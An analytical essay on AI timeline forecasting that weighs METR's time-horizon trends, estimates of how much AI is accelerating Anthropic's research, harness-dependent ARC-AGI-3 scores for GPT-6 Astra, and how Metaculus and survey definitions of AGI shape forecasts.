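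Two forecasters could agree about every measurement as it comes in and still expect an Automated Coder at different times, because they disagree about the horizon it needs. If both accept the 131-day trend, a forecaster who thinks it needs a horizon of one working month will expect it in mid-2027, while one who thinks it needs a year will expect it in autumn 2028. On the 207-day trend, they would expect it in spring 2028 and spring 2030.

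In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to anchor the forecast. Their favourite is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes a leading company's programmers faster. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, since a factor of one means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speed-up is 2 today, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

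Lifland and colleagues think the target is much less uncertain for speed-up than for the time horizon, but the current speed-up is uncertain too. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if the current speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and autumn 2027 if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Disagreement about the current speed-up therefore moves the forecast by two and a half years.

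Revenue is the other new basis for forecasts. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, though it also depends on prices and on which company is winning customers. Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from all three methods, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

### The case against the graph

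Some critics object to the 50% success rate. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and complains that the graph hardly addresses reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Requiring a higher success rate can make the horizon much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

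METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same rate, so it expects similar growth at higher success rates. If so, a stricter standard delays each milestone but doesn't change the growth rate. When the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as large as Claude Opus 4.5's, the delay on the 131-day trend is about 15 months. METR can't say how long the delay would be at 99%, because measuring that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve for the earlier example of a model with a one-hour horizon reaches 99% at about 20 seconds. Still, Marcus is right that METR's tasks leave room to measure progress at 80%. Todd also wanted to see Mythos's 80% result before deciding whether progress had sped up.

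A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are contrived, that METR timed a small, biased sample of people, and that the results are therefore almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they have clear instructions and software can score the answers. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. AI did worse on the messier ones, but it was improving on them about as fast as on the tidier ones.

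METR also checked the times on a few tasks from its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At that ratio, a 12-hour task might take someone who knows the code well between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

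Whether AI performance on messy work improves at the same rate is still in dispute. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. This is better evidence about real jobs than tests with automatic scoring, but it covers only four months and includes little or no data from Anthropic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. These results show a gap in November 2026, but one round of tests can't measure how fast it is closing.

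METR's evidence is weakest for its long tasks. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 lengths were estimates. METR said then that it was working on harder tasks.

### What longer tasks could settle

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them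 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Kokotajlo could point to the continued growth in coding, since his forecast begins with automated coding. Both could have expected these results, so the results do little to decide between their views. Repeating the judgment tasks for several years would be more informative. If scores on them start to rise as fast as coding scores did, it will be harder to argue that AI improves quickly only where software can check the answer.

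Longer tasks could also show whether the faster growth since 2024 has lasted, and whether the doubling time is getting shorter. But thirty one-month tasks with four human attempts each would take about 20,000 hours of skilled work, eight times the total for the 2025 paper. Timing a person on a one-year task would take a year, during which the horizon would grow about sevenfold if it kept doubling every 131 days. METR will therefore have to estimate the lengths of its longest tasks, and anyone who dislikes a result can dispute the estimates.

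No set of tasks can settle how long AI's time horizon must be before a company can do without programmers. Forecasters who disagree about this could each state a figure now. If one says a month and the other says ten years, a reliable measurement of a one-year horizon in 2028 would test the first forecast, provided they also agree to check whether companies still need programmers.

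## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend less on METR's time horizon than on how much AI speeds up AI development. If the speed-up grows with each new model, people who extend past trends will expect advanced AI too late. If it stays small, or rises once and stops, there is less reason to believe Kokotajlo's early dates.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). People disagree about what else contributed and whether the faster pace will last.

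### Faster staff and faster progress

AI can speed up an individual's work much more than it speeds up the improvement of a company's models. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time on a research project, and the rest is spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 45% as long, so the company does research 2.2 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the past improvement in its models came from research and half from using more computing power each year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the models will improve only 1.6 times as fast. Even that figure assumes the extra research is as useful as the earlier research, though researchers usually try their best ideas first.

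The factor of 12 comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's own staff. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

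AI also changes which work people do. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Even if today's experiments would have taken such a researcher 12 times as long without AI, the company gets far fewer than 12 times as many useful results, because without AI she would have skipped most of them and done the few she thought most valuable. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this objection to measuring acceleration by how much AI speeds up the company's current work.

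People had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier surveys. After the company reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and its own earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

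In a 2025 trial, METR tried to measure AI's effect on developers directly by randomly choosing which tasks they could use it for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. *AI 2027* was written without knowledge of this slowdown.

A later study was less reliable because of selection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data on how AI speeds up developers, but by then some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, and they could avoid having to by staying out of the study or not submitting those tasks. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, she works 1.5 times as fast overall. But if she submits only the tasks AI doesn't help with, because those are the ones she wouldn't mind doing by hand, the study will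 find no speed-up. The 2025 trial had less of this problem, but it tested much older tools than those Anthropic's staff were using in October 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR's researchers neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models themselves.

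Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. The team disagreed internally, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) thinks the finding is significant but notes that it may not carry over to more complex work.

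The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. We can count how many more tasks a new model solves, but we have to assume how much harder those tasks are than the ones earlier models solved. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, recent progress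 will look faster than it was.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference, and people who accept all the benchmark scores can still disagree about which is right. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores could distort the comparison and 1.9 might be the better figure for Anthropic.

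METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic's staff have no agreed figure, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

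So far AI has mostly helped people with their research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. But staff described early signs that this could change soon.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

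Publishing all the evidence might not have produced agreement either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it all together. For example, the number of experiments could rise because AI has made research faster, because the company has hired more people, or because researchers are testing worse ideas now that testing is easier. People who see the same data could disagree about how likely each explanation is.

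Outsiders also have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment. Suppose two of them each think there is a 30% chance that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress. One thinks METR is four times as likely to conclude this if it is true as if it is false. The other thinks METR is only 1.5 times as likely. After METR's assessment, the first should believe it with 63% probability and the second with 39%. Because the evidence isn't public, they can't examine it and argue about what it means, only about how far to trust METR.

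There are reasons for both attitudes. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it told readers where they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic could decline requests for data, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time.

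McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch article under a headline saying that Anthropic had warned it was very close to "RSI capability". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. A company could be close to this under almost any of METR's estimates, depending on what it means by "close".

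### How the estimates changed over the autumn

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of 2. METR later read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

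The estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to rule out a true figure above 2. If the error was about as large as the confidence interval on METR's index estimate implies, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which would make that chance lower. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

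The difference matters because Anthropic has set thresholds at which it will treat automated research as a greater danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of its assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The disagreement is now partly about how to classify a figure near 2, and better measurement can't easily settle it if the true value is close to the threshold.

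These are the main estimates:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's index estimate, with newer unreleased models, November | 1.9 |
| METR's index estimate for all developers | 1.4 |

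The figures from the system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, come from Zvi Mowshowitz's discussion of METR's assessment on his blog, thezvi. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

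In September, Ramez Naam concluded that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, a reasonable reading for someone without access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz has always doubted that conclusion, but he concedes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR was more cautious, and concluded only that these models tilt the evidence towards a lastingly faster pace and away from a single jump.

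Including unreleased models can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose a company normally releases a model three months after its staff begin using it. If an analyst dates the older models by public release and the newest by first internal use, a year of progress will appear to have taken nine months, a pace one third faster. Brinsa says one of the most useful dates METR had was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which can be used to date released and unreleased models the same way.

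Anyone who relies on published models will therefore tend to notice a change late. This will also be a problem for the question about 2031. If a company stops releasing its best models, its staff and the public could have different evidence about whether rapid progress has arrived.

### Ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it

Mowshowitz claims that METR's finding puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast by December 2026, and METR reported a doubling for October. But in August, the *AI 2027* team had judged that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

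Both could be right, since the authors graded many quantities and did so before METR published its assessment. METR's figure is also hard to compare with the scenario's. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving for any reason, including the steady growth in computing power, while the scenario's figure covers only how much AI speeds up research. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much of the earlier improvement came from computing power. The table below assumes half, for illustration, and uses METR's guess that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

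| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | Overall pace if AI were the only change | Pace of research if AI were the only change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The figures in the last column are comparable to the 1.9 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic is behind the scenario in the first row and well ahead of it in the other two. None of the three rows would surprise METR. If computing power had contributed nothing to the earlier improvement, the middle row's figure for research would be 1.8, roughly level with the scenario. The claim that events are ahead of *AI 2027* therefore depends on both METR's central estimate and an assumption about computing power.

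Others drew different conclusions from the same assessment. Mowshowitz says it shortened many people's timelines but his own only slightly, because he had already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The scenario has superintelligence by then, so Todd's projection is somewhat slower.

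### A feedback loop or a one-time gain

Several things could follow a doubling in one year. Anthropic may have made a single jump, for instance by training a much larger model, and may go back to its old pace. AI assistance may have made its researchers permanently faster, but with each new model adding little to their speed. Or there may be a feedback loop, in which better models keep making research faster and the pace continues to rise.

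Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. Suppose each gain equal to one year of progress at the old pace makes researchers 1.4 times as productive, and the next equal gain is 1.2 times as hard to achieve. The pace then rises by about 17% with each gain. If the next gain is instead 1.5 times as hard, the pace falls by about 7%. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this question in a METR note in July.

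METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

The next two years of index scores could help a good deal in telling these possibilities apart. The table shows how much progress each one implies, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's old pace. For the loop, it assumes that the pace is twice the old one in October 2026 and doubles every year after that.

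| | October 2026 to October 2027 | October 2027 to October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 1 | 1 |
| Permanently faster research | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback loop | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Suppose METR repeats its measurement with an error roughly as large as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that it got from different analysis choices. If we treat this range as a 95% interval, a result of 2 for the first year would favour permanently faster research over a one-time jump by about 50:1. A result of 2.9 would favour a feedback loop over permanently faster research by only about 3:1, but those two would be easy to tell apart by the second year. Most disputes about timelines will probably get much weaker evidence than this. However, the test requires benchmarks on which models can still improve, and Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

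METR also lists the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration even if AI had contributed nothing. A longer run of fast progress wouldn't remove this doubt, because it would still be measured against the slow period. Comparing Anthropic's progress with its competitors' over the same years would help more.

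Revenue is one possible check from outside the company, but it can give the same impression of acceleration for a different reason. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth rises towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. Counts of public discoveries are another possible check. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at these counts over time in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery.

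None of these measurements would show that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic could test this by giving its newest internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the other half. It could then compare how much each group's work improved the next model, rather than how productive people felt. The teams that had to wait might object, much as developers in METR's later study did not want to do certain tasks without AI. A less disruptive test would check whether the pace rises after staff get each new model, and whether it stays high when the company hires few people.

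Even a feedback loop at Anthropic might not persuade Erdil that an intelligence explosion can happen without many more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but computation may still have grown at its usual rate. If progress kept accelerating while a company could not get more chips, that would be much stronger evidence against his view.

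## Whether artificial general intelligence has arrived

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to settle because people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether it has arrived. This happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test had produced one of the most impressive results of the launch, declined to call the model AGI.

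### One model, two scores

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game.

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and with it Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

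| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points even when reasoning effort was set to none.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score and claims that Astra "saturates" the test. A footnote explains that OpenAI's harness changes two settings to match real-world performance better, and that these changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's argument for using its own harness predates Astra's result. It made the case in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level,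 but OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. However, the Astra announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. This is still a very large improvement.

### Brockman's argument and ARC Prize's

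Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, argues that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. Dating a technology in hindsight is reasonable, because the importance of an early version often becomes clear only when people see what it led to. But nobody can check his claim yet, and people in 2028 may still disagree about what AGI means.

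ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected this measure of efficiency to keep separating AI from people. ARC Prize still would not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

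ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It therefore treats passing the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. An observer might think an AGI would have a 95% chance of solving nearly all the games, and a strong system short of AGI a 40% chance. A pass would then favour AGI by about 2.4:1, and a failure would count against it by 12:1. Astra passed with the adapter and failed with the Standard harness, so the observer's odds differ by a factor of more than 28 depending on which run she counts, even though she accepts both scores.

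### Metaculus's two checklists

Brockman and ARC Prize had not agreed on a definition beforehand. Metaculus tries to avoid this problem by defining AGI with a separate checklist for each of two questions. In an early version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, Metaculus called any system that met the four criteria "an artificial general intelligence". It now calls such a system "weakly general AI".

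The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Its criteria combine a tougher Turing test with robotics and high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The copy of the question on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, specifies that the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio.

A capable system could miss most of these criteria for reasons that have little to do with its ability:

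| Criterion | How a capable system could miss it |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Nobody runs the contest any more |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Unlikely to be a problem |
| Beat 75% of students on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | The early version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet could easily have seen more |
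| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | No company has much reason to try |
| **General AI** | |
| Pass the two-hour Turing test, with judges who ask difficult questions | The developer may have trained the model to admit that it is an AI |
| Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Somebody has to connect the model to a suitable robot |
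| Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Mistakes in one subject's answer key could hold down a correct score |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Faulty tests could reject correct programs |

The Loebner criterion is the most awkward of the four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post, argues that it is the hardest to meet because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the system fail. The contest last used its traditional format in 2018 and ended after 2019. Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), within five weeks of opening it and ruled the outcome "ambiguous". The weakly general AI question requires only a test of the same type, so someone could organise one, but they would have to decide what counts as equivalent.

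Metaculus also requires "a single unified software system" and excludes a set of specialised programs joined for the purpose. Astra with OpenAI's adapter would probably qualify, since the adapter isn't specific to any task. It is less clear whether a model that writes its own specialised programs should qualify. In a third harness, Astra built separate tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game, including a maze solver and a program to predict how the guards would move.

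A public demonstration can settle the weakly general AI question, as can a confident, credible statement by a developer that its system meets the criteria. Brockman's remark about the AGI era doesn't count, because it wasn't about these criteria. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will decide by majority vote. This group is much smaller than the panel that will vote on the 2030 scenarios.

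### A date that keeps moving later

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 2 May 2027 in the summer of 2025. By the end of October the median was 17 October 2027, according to a later copy of the question (Anthony, 2020). It was 23 June 2028 in June 2026 and 23 August 2028 on 26 July. In about a year the median had moved almost 16 months later, while the time horizons of leading models had grown several-fold.

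A median forecast can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI, because an event that could have happened by now has not. In the summer of 2025 the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025 and a 75% chance by 9 May 2030. Interpolating between these dates gives a chance of somewhat more than a third by late July 2026. If no system qualified by then, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have spread that third over later dates, moving her median to the first half of 2029. The actual median was August 2028. This rough calculation suggests that other news moved the forecast at least half a year earlier, though not enough to offset a year of waiting.

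Forecasters may also doubt that anyone will run the tests. In a GPT-4-era discussion, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter thought that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when OpenAI or a similar company would find it worthwhile. If many forecasters think this way, the median forecast partly reflects how much interest they expect companies to have in old video games and Turing tests. Others may be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the written criteria.

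The explanations on the question's page are not much help. In October 2025, the list of key factors compiled by users included delays in connecting data centres to the grid and export controls on chips, but neither had received a vote. The two factors with the most votes were a war between China and Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, the latter presumably a joke.

The forecast for the harder question hardly changed. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 in the summer of 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026, after reaching June 2033 in between. In 2025 the crowd therefore expected the two milestones to be more than five years apart, and in 2026 about four. Whether Metaculus has become more optimistic about "AGI" depends on which of the two questions is meant.

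### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

A small change in a definition can affect forecasts far more than a year of news. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The even-odds date was 2047 when the question covered all tasks and 2116 when it covered all occupations, though both versions asked when unaided machines would be able to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

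The 69-year gap is more than five times the 13-year change in the tasks forecast since the 2022 survey, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about four specific ones, including surgeons and truck drivers, and asked respondents to name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed the answers later. Respondents may also have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have given the date when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND review, which describes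 the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. The even-odds date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away when respondents were given a probability and asked for a date, but 34 years away when they were given dates and asked for probabilities, even though the definition was the same.

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues concluded that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. From their review of the field, they judged that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition and have the same information. They don't estimate how much disagreement would remain, but the *AI 2027* team's August forecasts support their judgement, since the three authors used one definition of an Automated Coder and still gave medians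 more than two years apart.

### What a precise question can settle

In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word, in which the parties stop using the word and see whether they still disagree. An annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich shows why forecasters need such a test. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), the report's 2026 edition makes nine predictions for the next 12 months and ends with "AGI 2027", which it does not define. Benaich grades his predictions, and gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year. He says a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none. Someone who agrees with Brockman could say it had come true a month before Benaich published it, while experts on the LEAP panel, using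 a demanding definition, gave a median forecast of 2050.

Benaich could have avoided that argument by writing "a system that meets Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI". Brockman and ARC Prize could likewise drop the word AGI and agree that Astra solves almost all the games with OpenAI's adapter and just under two thirds with the Standard harness.

People might still disagree about which score matters more. A company buying Astra can use OpenAI's memory features, so the adapter score better reflects what it will get. Someone who wants to know how well a model decides on its own what to remember would learn more from the Standard score. If they disagree about which score better predicts how well models handle unfamiliar work, they could test this by comparing both scores with performance on such work across many models. But if they want to know different things, rewording the question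 won't make them agree on what to ask.

Precise criteria also have a drawback, because a system can meet all of them without bringing about the change people cared about. The tasks on both Metaculus lists are fairly short, and a system that can do them all may still be unable to handle a project that lasts for months. Longterm Wiki warns that such a system might not act independently enough to replace workers. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that satisfies the harder question won't deserve to be called AGI. The worry is reasonable, but the 76% figure is weak evidence for it because the market had very little money in it and its creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement.

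Metaculus's question on artificial general intelligence could also stay open after AI has taken over most office work, if nobody has tested whether AI can assemble a model car. A forecaster who had expected enormous change by 2031 would then get no credit for that prediction.

Forecasters could guard against both problems by also predicting a consequence they care about, which wouldn't require them to say whether a system was AGI. Suppose A thinks that if a system meets the criteria for general AI by the end of 2029, there is a 60% chance that employment in office jobs will fall by a quarter within two years. B thinks the chance is 10%. If a system meets the criteria and employment falls that far, the result will favour A by 6:1. If a system meets them but employment doesn't fall that far, the result will favour B by 2.25:1.

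## How far results since 2020 have moved the forecasts

None of the disputes described so far has ended, but results since 2020 have led most AI forecasters to predict earlier dates and have brought some who began far apart closer together. Anyone who thinks evidence cannot settle disagreements about AI timelines has to explain these shifts.

### From fifty years to five

The largest change is on Metaculus. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord cites a graph in which the crowd's forecast went from AGI in about 50 years to AGI in about five, over a period of five years. After subtracting the five years that passed, the expected date moved about 40 years earlier. The graph comes from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It seems to use the definition of AGI from Metaculus's harder question, since 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* discusses a Metaculus definition that includes robotics.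 *Shrinking AGI timelines* also suggests that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Some of the change may therefore come from new forecasters joining rather than earlier ones changing their minds.

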